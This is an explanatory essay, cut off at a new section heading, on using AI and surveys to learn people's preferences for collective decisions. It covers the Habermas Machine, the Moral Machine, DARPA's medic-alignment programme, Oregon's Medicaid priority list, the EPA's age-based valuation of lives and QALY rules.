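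In an August 2024 pilot, 100 Americans spent a median of 26 minutes writing about abortion. The system produced five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then showed all five statements to 100 other people and assigned 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

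Most of this good result did not depend on the method. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements, 78 of the same 100 people gave those ratings. The method had a clearer advantage on the guarantee itself. The largest group that could object to the method's slate, using a statement from the direct prompt's slate, had 5 members. The largest group that could object to the direct prompt's slate, using a statement from the method's, had 9. Neither number is close to the 20 needed for a violation, although the researchers could check only a handful of alternatives.

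It is also unclear how much is gained by having AI write new statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compared AI-written statements with statements that voting rules picked from an existing list, and the voting rules did slightly better. Among conservative voters, the AI-written statements did consistently worse than the best voting rule, and sometimes worse than a statement picked at random. A council could guard against this by including residents' own sentences among the drafts.

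### What public bodies have done

Governments mostly use AI to summarise what people have told them, which is simpler than writing and ranking collective statements. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) draws on an OECD study of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common use in those cases was "sense-making", in which software sorts and summarises large numbers of comments. The brief illustrates nine types of use, and in none of its examples did a model draft statements and rank them by predicted endorsement.

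In 2024, residents of Cambridge, England, commented on design guidelines for the north of the city. An AI tool helped analyse the comments and write a report, cutting the time needed by about half. The city used the comments to draft five design principles, then asked for more comments. The same year, more than 18,000 people in Finland took part in a national consultation through Polis, a platform where participants vote on each other's short statements. Polis maps where groups agree, so it can find common ground without using AI to write anything.

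*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes two more recent American examples that follow the same pattern. Engaged California, a state programme, first used AI to bring together residents' views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. The city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use policy. Weinberg reports no decision that followed from either exercise, and neither publication describes an AI-written statement that bound a public body.

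Officials still decide whether to listen. A resident who reads that a city "used AI to hear 4,000 voices" learns how the city processed the comments, but not whether they changed anything. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes that people be able to trace a summary back to what participants wrote, contest it, and see how it connects to a decision. These conditions seem reasonable for any public body to meet before it quotes such a summary in support of a policy.

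### Whether the method can grow

The main attraction of AI-written statements is scale. The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine describes an earlier reform of kidney allocation in the United States that took 20 years, though patients and doctors praised its public consultation. A language model could at least produce a text from a thousand written opinions in an afternoon, which is too little time for any human mediator to combine them.

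Nobody has shown that this method would write good statements for large groups. The experiments used groups of about five, and Tessler and colleagues say that seeking endorsement from a very large group might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. People could inspect the statements at every layer, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But if one person at each table raises the same concern about disabled access, and every table's statement leaves it out as a lone objection, the concern disappears at the first layer even though 100 people share it.

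Ordinary summaries have a similar weakness. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which describe harm to one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary in which they appear under "community impact". Fish and colleagues encountered blandness in early tests, when their language model sometimes wrote that abortion was a sensitive subject on which people disagreed. Almost anyone could endorse that statement, and a legislator would learn nothing from it, so they added a filter for such statements. A slate also reduces the pressure towards blandness, since no statement has to please everybody. A single statement can reduce it by setting out what the group disagrees about.

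Participants' time is a further limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with faster mediation, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Participants can also skew the result by deliberately misstating their views, a risk that both Tessler and colleagues and Gudiño-Rosero raise.

### What happens to the argument

Participants in the Habermas Machine never speak to one another. This protects shy people from loud ones and lets everyone say what they think without embarrassment, but it also means nobody has to answer a question from someone who disagrees. In two thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Perhaps they had learned something from the others, and they may also have found it easier to adopt a well-written paragraph than to improve their own.

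Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for agreement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of where the group stands without sharing every view in it. That is a sensible use of the tool, but officials would then have to present the statement as a description of the group's views, not its shared opinion.

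Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that members of a citizens' assembly who have worked together for months come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they propose. Five strangers who each approved a generated statement have no such relationship and are unlikely to defend it at a council meeting. But Revel and Pénigaud also point out that assemblies can encourage conformity, and that their organisers choose the experts and usually the question. Only about 8 to 13% of people invited to an assembly accept.

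### Discovering opinions or settling them

Revel and Pénigaud mainly argue that these tools should help people discover what they think and should never make binding decisions. They start from the claim that the public has no complete set of preferences that a better instrument could measure. What people say they want depends on which options they see, what they have been reading, and whether they answer in public or in private. As in the ward example, the result also depends on the voting rule. A collective statement is therefore one of several reasonable pictures of a group. Revel and Pénigaud compare it to a compass, which helps people find their way but does not prescribe a route.

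This alone does not rule out binding use, because elections depend on context too. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves and answer it by comparing what citizens can check and control in each case. Anyone can understand that each person has one vote and that somebody counts the votes, but nobody can verify in the same way that a language model gave equal weight to 1,000 paragraphs. Citizens can also question a politician about a decision and vote them out, whereas a model asked to justify its statement will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with how it wrote the statement. Revel and Pénigaud add that people might stop challenging the system if they came to regard it as wiser than themselves.

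The point about checking is the most persuasive, though it is weaker for small groups. Five neighbours can read all five opinions and judge whether the statement is fair. Residents of a city of 500,000 can't do this, and officials would be most tempted to rely on AI at that scale.

A council could instead put an AI-drafted statement to an ordinary vote. Its authority would then come from the vote, which everyone can understand, and councillors would still have to answer for what they did with the result. But residents who can only accept or reject a draft have no say over the alternatives, and the ward example showed how much power the people who write the list of options have. A check that Fish and colleagues suggest for high-stakes uses would help. Participants would vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the AI's slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only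 if none of the participants' statements revealed a large group that the slate had failed to represent.

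## Copying human choices in emergencies

In an emergency, there is no time to consult the people at risk, some of whom may be unconscious. A self-driving car whose brakes fail has a second or two to respond, and a military medic facing a dozen casualties has minutes. A machine that makes these decisions therefore needs its priorities set in advance. Experienced professionals often disagree about whom to save first. Researchers have tried to learn these priorities from the general public and from individual experts.

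### What the public chose

The largest attempt to learn from the public is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used to train their voting system. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report in *The Moral Machine experiment* that it collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

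Visitors see two possible outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes and click on the one they prefer. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The website also randomly varies who is inside the car, who is crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. This design produces about 26 million possible dilemmas, so almost nobody sees the same one twice. Researchers can use the data to separate the effects of many factors, but not to check whether people would give the same answer if they saw a dilemma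 again.

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the measure is:

effect of age = P(sparing a young character) − P(sparing an old character)

The result was 0.49, which means people saved the young group in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old. The other two strong preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. People had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

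The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. Three clusters emerged:

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young than the others did. Respondents in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for the young and also favoured women and fit people more, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker.

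In countries with more economic inequality, respondents more strongly preferred to save people of high status. A carmaker that adopted local preferences would therefore protect poor pedestrians least in the places where they are already worst off.

### Why no car uses the answers

No carmaker or regulator is known to have built the Moral Machine's results into a vehicle or a rule. Audi's specialist in the ethics of self-driving cars responded to the results by calling for a social consensus about which risks to accept, as Laursen (2018) reported in *Fortune*. Five years after the website opened, one of its creators, Jean-François Bonnefon, still saw no clear framework for reaching such a consensus, according to VentureBeat. An official German commission had already proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of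 the strongest preferences in the data.

One objection is that the dilemmas are unrealistic. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who compared worrying about them to worrying about how automated cars would handle asteroid strikes. The scenarios also assume that the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues accept that this is "technologically unrealistic", but argue that society needs to agree on rules for such crashes, however rare they are.

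That is a fair defence of having a rule, but cars much more often have to divide small risks between road users, a problem Awad and colleagues also mention. For example, a car that moves away from a lorry may have to pass closer to a cyclist. Someone who would save three pedestrians over one passenger has not said how much extra risk to the cyclist is acceptable to make the passenger slightly safer. The survey's answers concern deaths that are certain to happen, so they give engineers little help with dividing small risks.

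The respondents also chose to take part. Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. That group leaves out many of the pedestrians those cars could hit. Awad and colleagues note that the clusters match cultural groupings found in earlier research, which suggests that the answers are not just noise, but a biased sample could produce the same pattern. They conclude that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies want.

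The website also doesn't let users decline to choose. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that when researchers added neutral options to similar dilemmas, many participants picked them. As with the coin flips in the kidney studies, some recorded preferences may come from people who would have refused to choose if they could.

Even a sound, representative survey would only describe opinion. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using survey answers as a benchmark for whether an algorithm acts morally, because such a benchmark can measure only how people label the dilemmas on average. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why, since there will be a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not ask policymakers to obey the results. Warning officials about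 possible backlash may be the best use of the data, and it does not require putting a preference model in the car.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, chose to model algorithms on experts' decisions instead. It announced its In the Moment programme in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme's first subject was battlefield triage, in which a medic decides which casualties to treat first.

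DARPA calls a decision difficult if respected experts would choose differently and there is no correct choice. The person deciding is also short of time, unsure of the facts and torn between competing values. Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones, which is impossible for such decisions. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead studies whether a machine decides as a particular person would, and whether that makes people more willing to delegate to it. Turek (2024), who manages the programme, defines trust as this willingness in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, and contrasts the programme's focus on human attributes with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates.

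The most recent experiments measured four attributes:

- Merit focus: how far a medic's priorities depend on patients' moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus: how far they depend on patients' links to the medic's own military unit.
- Personal safety: how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to continuing with the current ones.

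Researchers measure the attributes by asking medics to choose between actions in short scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of 62 scenarios, including one about a shooting at a shop. An ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded man when the police identify him as an armed robber who shot the clerk. The clerk is still inside, just as badly hurt, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. Someone who cares a lot about merit would probably unload the robber and take the clerk, while someone who puts more weight on continuing care for a current patient would leave with the robber.

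A medic's scores on the attributes form a profile, which works as a small preference model. The profile is easy to read, but it can represent only the considerations the researchers chose to measure.

### Matching a machine to the profile

The software company Kitware built one of the programme's decision-making systems. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain the method, which they tested on general moral questions and chatbot responses. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the method's use for triage.

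1. A language model receives the scenario, all the options, a definition of one attribute and five similar examples that already have scores.
2. It writes a short explanation and scores every option on that attribute from 0 to 1. It does the same for each of the other attributes.
3. A formula compares each option's scores with the person's profile and picks the closest option.

The formula is the ordinary distance between two points:

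distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here s₁ is the option's score on the first attribute and t₁ is the target value in the profile. Suppose a drunk driver from the medic's own unit has hit a soldier from another unit, and their injuries are equally serious. The table shows the result for two medics. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.6 and an affiliation focus of 0.8, while Medic B's values are 0.8 and 0.3.

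| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Treat the other soldier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The machine would treat the driver first if it were copying Medic A, and the other soldier first if it were copying Medic B.

The language model only scores the options, so a reviewer can check whether a bad decision came from a wrong score or from the profile. Developers can also switch to another person's profile without retraining the model. However, the distance formula weights every attribute equally in every case. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the decision.

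The formula can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose only affiliation matters, and picking the comrade scores 0.9 while picking the other patient scores 0.1. A medic whose choices in such cases average 0.6 picks the comrade about 62% of the time. The machine picks the comrade every time, because 0.9 is closer to 0.6 than 0.1 is. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) represents each attribute as a spread of choices instead of a single number. That would at least let a developer see that the medic was inconsistent, and a machine could vary its choices to match. Patients might reasonably object to this randomness, as they might in the kidney exchange.

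### What medics trusted

Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found no significant link between how closely a machine matched a person and how much that person trusted it. They then ran another study with clearer scenarios. This time a closer match predicted trust for one attribute, the priority given to saving as many lives as possible, but not reliably for the other, the priority given to patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, they found a link for both. Changing the scoring after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, so a new study with new participants was stronger evidence than the rescoring.

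McVay, de Visser and colleagues presented a study in 2026, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants first answered questions that measured their attributes. They then saw decisions from a machine set to a profile close to their own, a machine set to a very different profile, and a baseline language model with no profile. They rated how much they trusted each.

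| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between alignment and trust, one attribute | 0.22 |
| Correlation between alignment and trust, several attributes | 0.23 |
| Forced choices in which participants preferred the aligned machine to the baseline | 85% |

Alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The rest came from other differences between people and cases or from noise in the ratings.

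The 85% result is compatible with alignment explaining little of the medics' overall trust. A forced choice records which machine someone prefers, but not by how much. If most medics trusted the aligned machine slightly more than the baseline, they could choose it nearly every time.

Kitware describes the programme's goal as raising the preference for aligned machines over baseline ones from 60% to 85%, which this result achieves. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same goal as increasing the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. The 85% doesn't show what share of their decisions medics would delegate, because they had to choose between two machines and could not keep the decision for themselves.

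In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of everyday dilemmas, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose between three AI advisers or reject them all. People rejected all three 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The participants were not medics and faced no emergency, but the triage experiments would be more informative if they also let people reject every option.

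### Virtual reality and cyber defence

Answers to written scenarios may not predict what a medic does when surrounded by casualties. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move around a scene and treat patients in any order. The attribute scores from the questionnaires predicted several kinds of behaviour, including the order of treatment, decisions about evacuation, and responses to a threat. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect more than how people answer questions, though it does not show that the medics' behaviour was good for the patients.

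Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with DARPA in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), participants completed desktop and virtual reality scenarios, reviewed another "medic's" decisions, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Hiding this separates the effect of shared priorities from people's attitudes to AI, but in a real emergency medics would know they were delegating to an AI. Dstl's account gives no results.

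Kitware has also begun extending the approach to cyber defence. Someone defending a computer network has to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping the system running. If an intruder gets into a hospital's network, shutting down a server might protect patients' records but leave doctors unable to read them. Kitware is testing autonomous agents for such decisions in simulations, and describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which no person approves each action. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence only as a possible future direction, and neither they nor Kitware reports a test of whether human defenders trust the agents.

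The case for copying a person seems weaker in cyber defense than in triage. Defenders also disagree about priorities, but they can often find out later whether an action stopped the intruder and how long the system was down. When developers can measure outcomes like these, they should do so in addition to measuring trust.

### From trust to good decisions

If medics trust a machine because it decides as they do, it is only as good as they are, so their willingness to delegate to it doesn't show that it decides well. A careless medic who trusts an accurate copy of himself raises the correlation between alignment and trust just as much as an excellent medic does.

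Trust can be misplaced even when there is a right answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counted physicians as over-relying on an AI system when they ranked it first for reliance although its answer was wrong. Over-reliance was 23.9% for the better of two systems built on OpenAI's o3 model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more to an AI when they were more confident that it would be accurate.

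These findings suggest one way alignment could mislead medics. A medic who sees a machine make the choice she would have made may assume it is also good at other tasks, such as reading vital signs. Researchers could test this by offering medics a choice between a machine that shares their priorities but makes clinical mistakes and one that has different priorities but gets the medicine right. If medics preferred the first, alignment would be making errors harder to notice.

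A machine can also match people's decisions without sharing their reasons. Park and colleagues varied advisers' reasons and recommendations separately. When people chose whom to ask for advice, their most common choice (40%) was an adviser that appealed to the values they cared about but recommended the opposite of the decision those values favoured. Advisers that appealed to those values and recommended the matching decision became more popular when people chose one to use for new tasks. So people may want a machine to challenge them when they ask it for advice, but to agree with them when they delegate a decision to it. A medic with time to consult a machine might gain more from one that challenges her first choice than from one that repeats it.

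The programme's experiments also differed from its aim. DARPA wanted to copy trusted experts, and Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other people, but the experiments matched machines to the person deciding whether to delegate. By that measure, a novice with poor priorities should trust a machine that matches him more than one that matches an expert medic.

### A medic who favours his own unit

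Suppose two soldiers have equally serious injuries, and one belongs to the medic's own unit. A medic who usually treats comrades first scores high on affiliation focus, and a machine set to his profile also treats comrades first. If he trusts the machine more as a result, the experiment supports the programme's hypothesis. But the soldier from the other unit might see only that a machine has copied the medic's favouritism.

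The programme's own earlier research treated this difference as a matter of fairness. Hu and colleagues defined fairness as treating people the same way, whatever their group membership, identity or past actions, and gave favouring members of one's own group as an example of unfairness. Their method could produce high or low levels of any attribute on request. Across six attributes, their best model picked the "low" option 86% of the time when they asked for it. The technique can therefore make a machine unfair as well as fair, and the alignment score would be just as high.

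DARPA replies that these cases have no agreed right answer, so nobody can mark the medic's choice wrong. It compares the problem to medical imaging, where specialists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. If an algorithm's line falls within the range of the specialists' lines, developers can call its performance comparable to a human's.

The reply is right that a single accuracy score would be misleading when careful experts disagree. But the comparison with imaging is weaker than it looks. An organ has an actual edge, and specialists draw it in different places because the image is unclear. Two medics can disagree about favouring comrades even when they see the patients equally clearly. The range of their choices shows what medics do, including any prejudice that many of them share.

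Experts can disagree about the best answer while agreeing that some answers are unacceptable. When two patients are equally injured, there may be no medical reason to treat one first, but other rules can still exclude some ways of choosing. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that, under the law of war, only medical reasons, not nationality, can justify treating one patient before another. A profile that put compatriots ahead of wounded enemies would break that rule, even if many medics trusted it.

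Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, for instance by giving lower priority to people with severe disabilities because a medic cares strongly about quality of life. They add that it raises questions of accountability if results depart from normal standards. They argue that profiles should add to official medical doctrine and never override it.

Faster treatment is one argument for the programme, because many people might die while waiting for a medic. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating decisions to machines would allow larger groups of casualties to get treatment sooner. That could be a large benefit, but an unaligned machine that followed sound medical rules could work just as fast. Alignment helps only if medics would otherwise refuse to use the machine, or if the medic's own priorities improve its decisions.

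Copying a medic's choices is easier to justify for some attributes than for others. Whether to stay with a patient or search for more casualties is partly a matter of professional judgement, and good medics could reasonably differ. An army could let each medic set that preference within limits, then check how many patients survived. It should not offer the same setting for affiliation focus just because some medics would trust the machine more if it favoured their friends.

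## Preferences that should not decide

An army might accurately measure its medics' preference for treating their own unit first and still refuse to act on it, because a soldier's place in the queue should not depend on who his friends are. A better survey or voting rule would not change that reason. Hospitals and governments face the same choice whenever a preference model gives weight to something that may not belong in the decision.

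### Four kinds of suspect preference

A misinformed preference depends on a factual mistake. Someone might pass over a kidney patient whose skin cancer is in remission because they wrongly think the cancer will soon kill her. Researchers can give that person the facts and ask again, so they have little reason to keep the first answer.

A prejudiced preference comes from hostility to a group or a belief that its members matter less, and facts may not change it. Someone who passes over a patient with Down's syndrome for a kidney transplant may know exactly how long the patient would live with a new kidney and still think those years are worth less than other people's.

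People form adaptive preferences by getting used to deprivation. A woman who has always lived three hours from the nearest dialysis clinic may say in a survey that distance does not matter to her. If the health authority takes her at her word, it will build the next clinic for people who have learned to expect more. But ignoring her answer would also deny her a say. The authority would do better to ask what she would choose if a nearby clinic were a real possibility.

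An other-regarding preference is about what happens to somebody else. It can be hostile or generous, as when a respondent wants a kidney to go to a mother for her children's sake. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* lecture slides, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, call preferences about other people's choices "nosy". If 10 residents need a ramp on the bus and 50 would rather not travel with wheelchair users, counting everyone's preferences equally lets the 50 decide whether the 10 can travel.

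People who answer kidney allocation surveys are always choosing for strangers, so a public body cannot exclude all preferences about other people. It has to separate acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones, but a pairwise comparison does not record reasons. American officials twice had to decide whether to act on preferences that might rest on unacceptable reasons, long before anyone proposed having machines learn them.

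### Oregon's priority list

Around 1990, Oregon set out to offer Medicaid to more of its residents by paying for fewer treatments. A state commission ranked 709 condition-treatment pairs, and the state would pay only for those above a cutoff.

The commission wanted its estimate of each treatment's benefit to reflect how bad the public thought various health problems were. The federal Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, describes how it found out. Interviewers made about 4,500 phone calls and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to rate 23 symptoms and several combinations of limits on daily life, as if each were permanent, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission averaged weights that it calculated as follows:

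weight = −(rating of best health − rating of the problem) / 100

For someone who rated best health at 90 and trouble talking at 72, trouble talking had a weight of −0.18. A treatment's benefit was the expected quality of life with it minus the expected quality of life without it, on a scale where death was 0 and perfect health was 1.

In August 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused to approve the plan. HHS (1992) concluded that the list rested substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, which conflicts with the Americans with Disabilities Act. It argued that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability systematically underestimate the quality of life of people who have one. Oregon's data showed this pattern. People who had never needed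 a walker or wheelchair gave needing one an average weight of −0.385, while the 78 who had needed one gave it an average of −0.238.

Using only the ratings of people with experience might not have solved Oregon's problem. The table applies both weights to two treatments, using the commission's method.

| Benefit of treatment | Ratings from people without experience | Ratings from people with experience |
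|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of needing a walker or wheelchair from 90% to 20% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Saves the life of someone who will still need one | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Ratings from people who have lived with a disability raise the value of saving a disabled person's life but lower the value of treating the disability. The Office of Technology Assessment found that using these ratings would usually move treatments down the priority list. Six treatments would have crossed the funding line, three in each direction, so changing the respondents would have helped some disabled patients and harmed others.

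A sceptic could call the experienced ratings adaptive preferences, arguing that people who use wheelchairs have lowered their expectations. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, a systematic review, suggests a different explanation. Young wheelchair users define quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which standard questionnaires do not explicitly measure. People who judge their lives by those things may know more about life in a wheelchair than a stranger on the phone does. But someone content with that life might still accept a treatment that helped her walk.

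Oregon argued that the survey had a limited effect, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that it was not an important influence on the final order. But HHS replied that, by the state's own figures, replacing every survey value with 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one service 161 places. Dropping the survey would not have met all of HHS's objections, because it also objected to changes the commissioners had made by hand. Those changes favoured treatments that restored independence.

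Thirty-eight per cent of respondents to Oregon's survey contradicted themselves, for example by rating a health problem above the best possible health. People on Medicaid or low incomes and members of ethnic minorities did so more often. Oregon could have removed the inconsistent answers, but it would then have had fewer answers from the people who depended on the programme.

The Justice Department advised in January 1993 that Oregon could rank treatments by medical effectiveness, according to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, and the new administration approved an amended plan in March. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reported that the plan would extend coverage to 120,000 more people. The list has lasted over 30 years, but Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* says federal officials have told the state to stop using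 it by 1 January 2027. It does not give their reason, so the decision is not evidence that they now share the 1992 objections.

### A lower value for older lives

In Oregon, people rated other people's lives, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was criticized over estimates of what older people would pay to protect their own lives.

When the EPA compares a regulation's costs with its benefits, it puts a dollar value on preventing a death. Economists partly base this value on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $37 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $3.7 million to prevent one expected death.

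The Environmental Protection Agency traditionally used the same value for preventing a death, whatever the person's age. Seelye and Tierney (2003) reported in *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* that officials had added an alternative calculation to two studies of air pollution. This calculation used $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people over 70, which is 37% less. The difference came from foreign surveys in which older people were willing to pay about a third less than younger adults to reduce their risk.

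For Clear Skies, a plan to cut pollution from power plants, the main calculation put the benefits at $93 billion and the alternative put them at $11 billion. The lower value for older people can explain only part of that gap. The main calculation valued each death prevented at about $6.1 million, while the lower value for people over 70 was $2.3 million. Even if every death prevented had been that of someone over 70, using the lower value would have reduced the $93 billion only to about $35 billion, so other assumptions must account for the rest.

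Defenders of the discount argued that an older person has fewer years to lose. The economists Hahn and Wallsten imagined a fire chief who could rescue either older people or toddlers. In *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*, the Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would buy enough pumps to rescue both. That is a fair point about fires, but no government can afford to remove every risk.

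A better objection is that what people will pay for their own safety does not determine how much protection they deserve. Poor people can pay less than rich people, but few would accept that as a reason to give them dirtier air. This objection holds even if the older respondents were neither prejudiced nor misinformed, because the agency was using their answers for a purpose they had not been asked about.

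The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reported protests by older people and environmentalists. On 7 May 2003, the EPA's head announced that the agency would stop using the method. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) suggested that supporters of stricter rules found the charge of age discrimination convenient for mobilising older voters, since older people suffer most from pollution. They may have used it that way, but the charge could still be correct.

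John Graham, who oversaw the review of regulations at the White House, then told all agencies to drop the adjustment. His officials had rechecked the foreign surveys and found them inadequate, and a survey of older Americans had not reproduced the difference. The official reason was that the evidence for the adjustment was poor, not that older lives should count equally as a matter of principle. Later guidance ruled out specific age adjustments but still let agencies count the years of life that a rule would save, which also tends to favour the young.

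### Filters that are now law

In 2017, a German commission ruled out distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable crashes, but it allowed general programming to reduce the number of people hurt. Since 2021, German law has barred autonomous vehicles from weighing human lives by personal characteristics. A German carmaker therefore could not use the strong preference for the young found among Moral Machine respondents, even if every German shared it.

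American limits mostly concern the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a weight for its quality. Ten years at a quality of 0.8 count as 8 QALYs. These weights usually come from public surveys, as Oregon's did. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (2025) uses an example in which ten people can have a treatment that would give a person without a disability 20 more years, and a disabled person 15 more years at a quality of 0.8.

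| Who gets the treatment | QALYs | Years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 9 people without a disability, 1 with | 192 | 195 |
| 5 people without a disability, 5 with | 160 | 175 |

Someone who wanted the most QALYs would choose the first group. Removing the quality weight only narrows the gap from 32 to 20, because the disabled patients in the example also have shorter lives.

Defenders of QALYs reply that most people would give up some of their remaining life for better health, so a year in poor health is worth less to them. *The QALY is ableist* describes this argument but points out that some health states have negative values because survey respondents judged them worse than death. Extending the life of someone in such a state then counts as a loss, even if that person wants to live.

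The Affordable Care Act bars Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers, as the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023) notes in a letter supporting wider protection. A broader federal rule, *Value assessment methods* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to organisations that receive HHS funding. They may not deny someone a service, or give them an unequal chance of it, by using a measure that treats extending a person's life as worth less because of a disability.

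Under HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), this rule took effect on 8 July 2024, and it still appears to be in force. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) changed only the deadlines for accessible websites and apps, and a separate HHS proposal concerns gender identity. The rule is about extending life, so it does not clearly stop a hospital from using quality weights to compare treatments that only relieve symptoms. A hospital could not use the 0.8 in the example to turn disabled patients away, but it could perhaps still count the years that each patient would gain.

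Enforcement may matter as much as the wording. NCD (2022), the federal advisory council on disability, complained that Oregon still used QALYs, as the state had confirmed, and that federal officials were not checking state plans for them. The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would ban QALYs from all federal health programmes, was still in committee in June 2026. When the House passed an earlier version on party lines, a leading Democrat called it a "Trojan horse" against efforts to cut drug prices, according to the Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House But Its Vague Ban Against 'Similar Measures'*.

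Researchers still disagree about whether QALYs are unfair. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced a study that found no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people, but they can still do so in particular decisions. As the Oregon figures show, a low quality weight reduces the value assigned to saving a disabled person's life and increases the value assigned to treating the disability, so the effect depends on which treatments are being considered for funding.

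### Drinking, weight, children and crime

Surveys about who should receive a kidney have described patients by their drinking, obesity, dependants and past crimes. There is a case for ignoring the public's answers on each of these.

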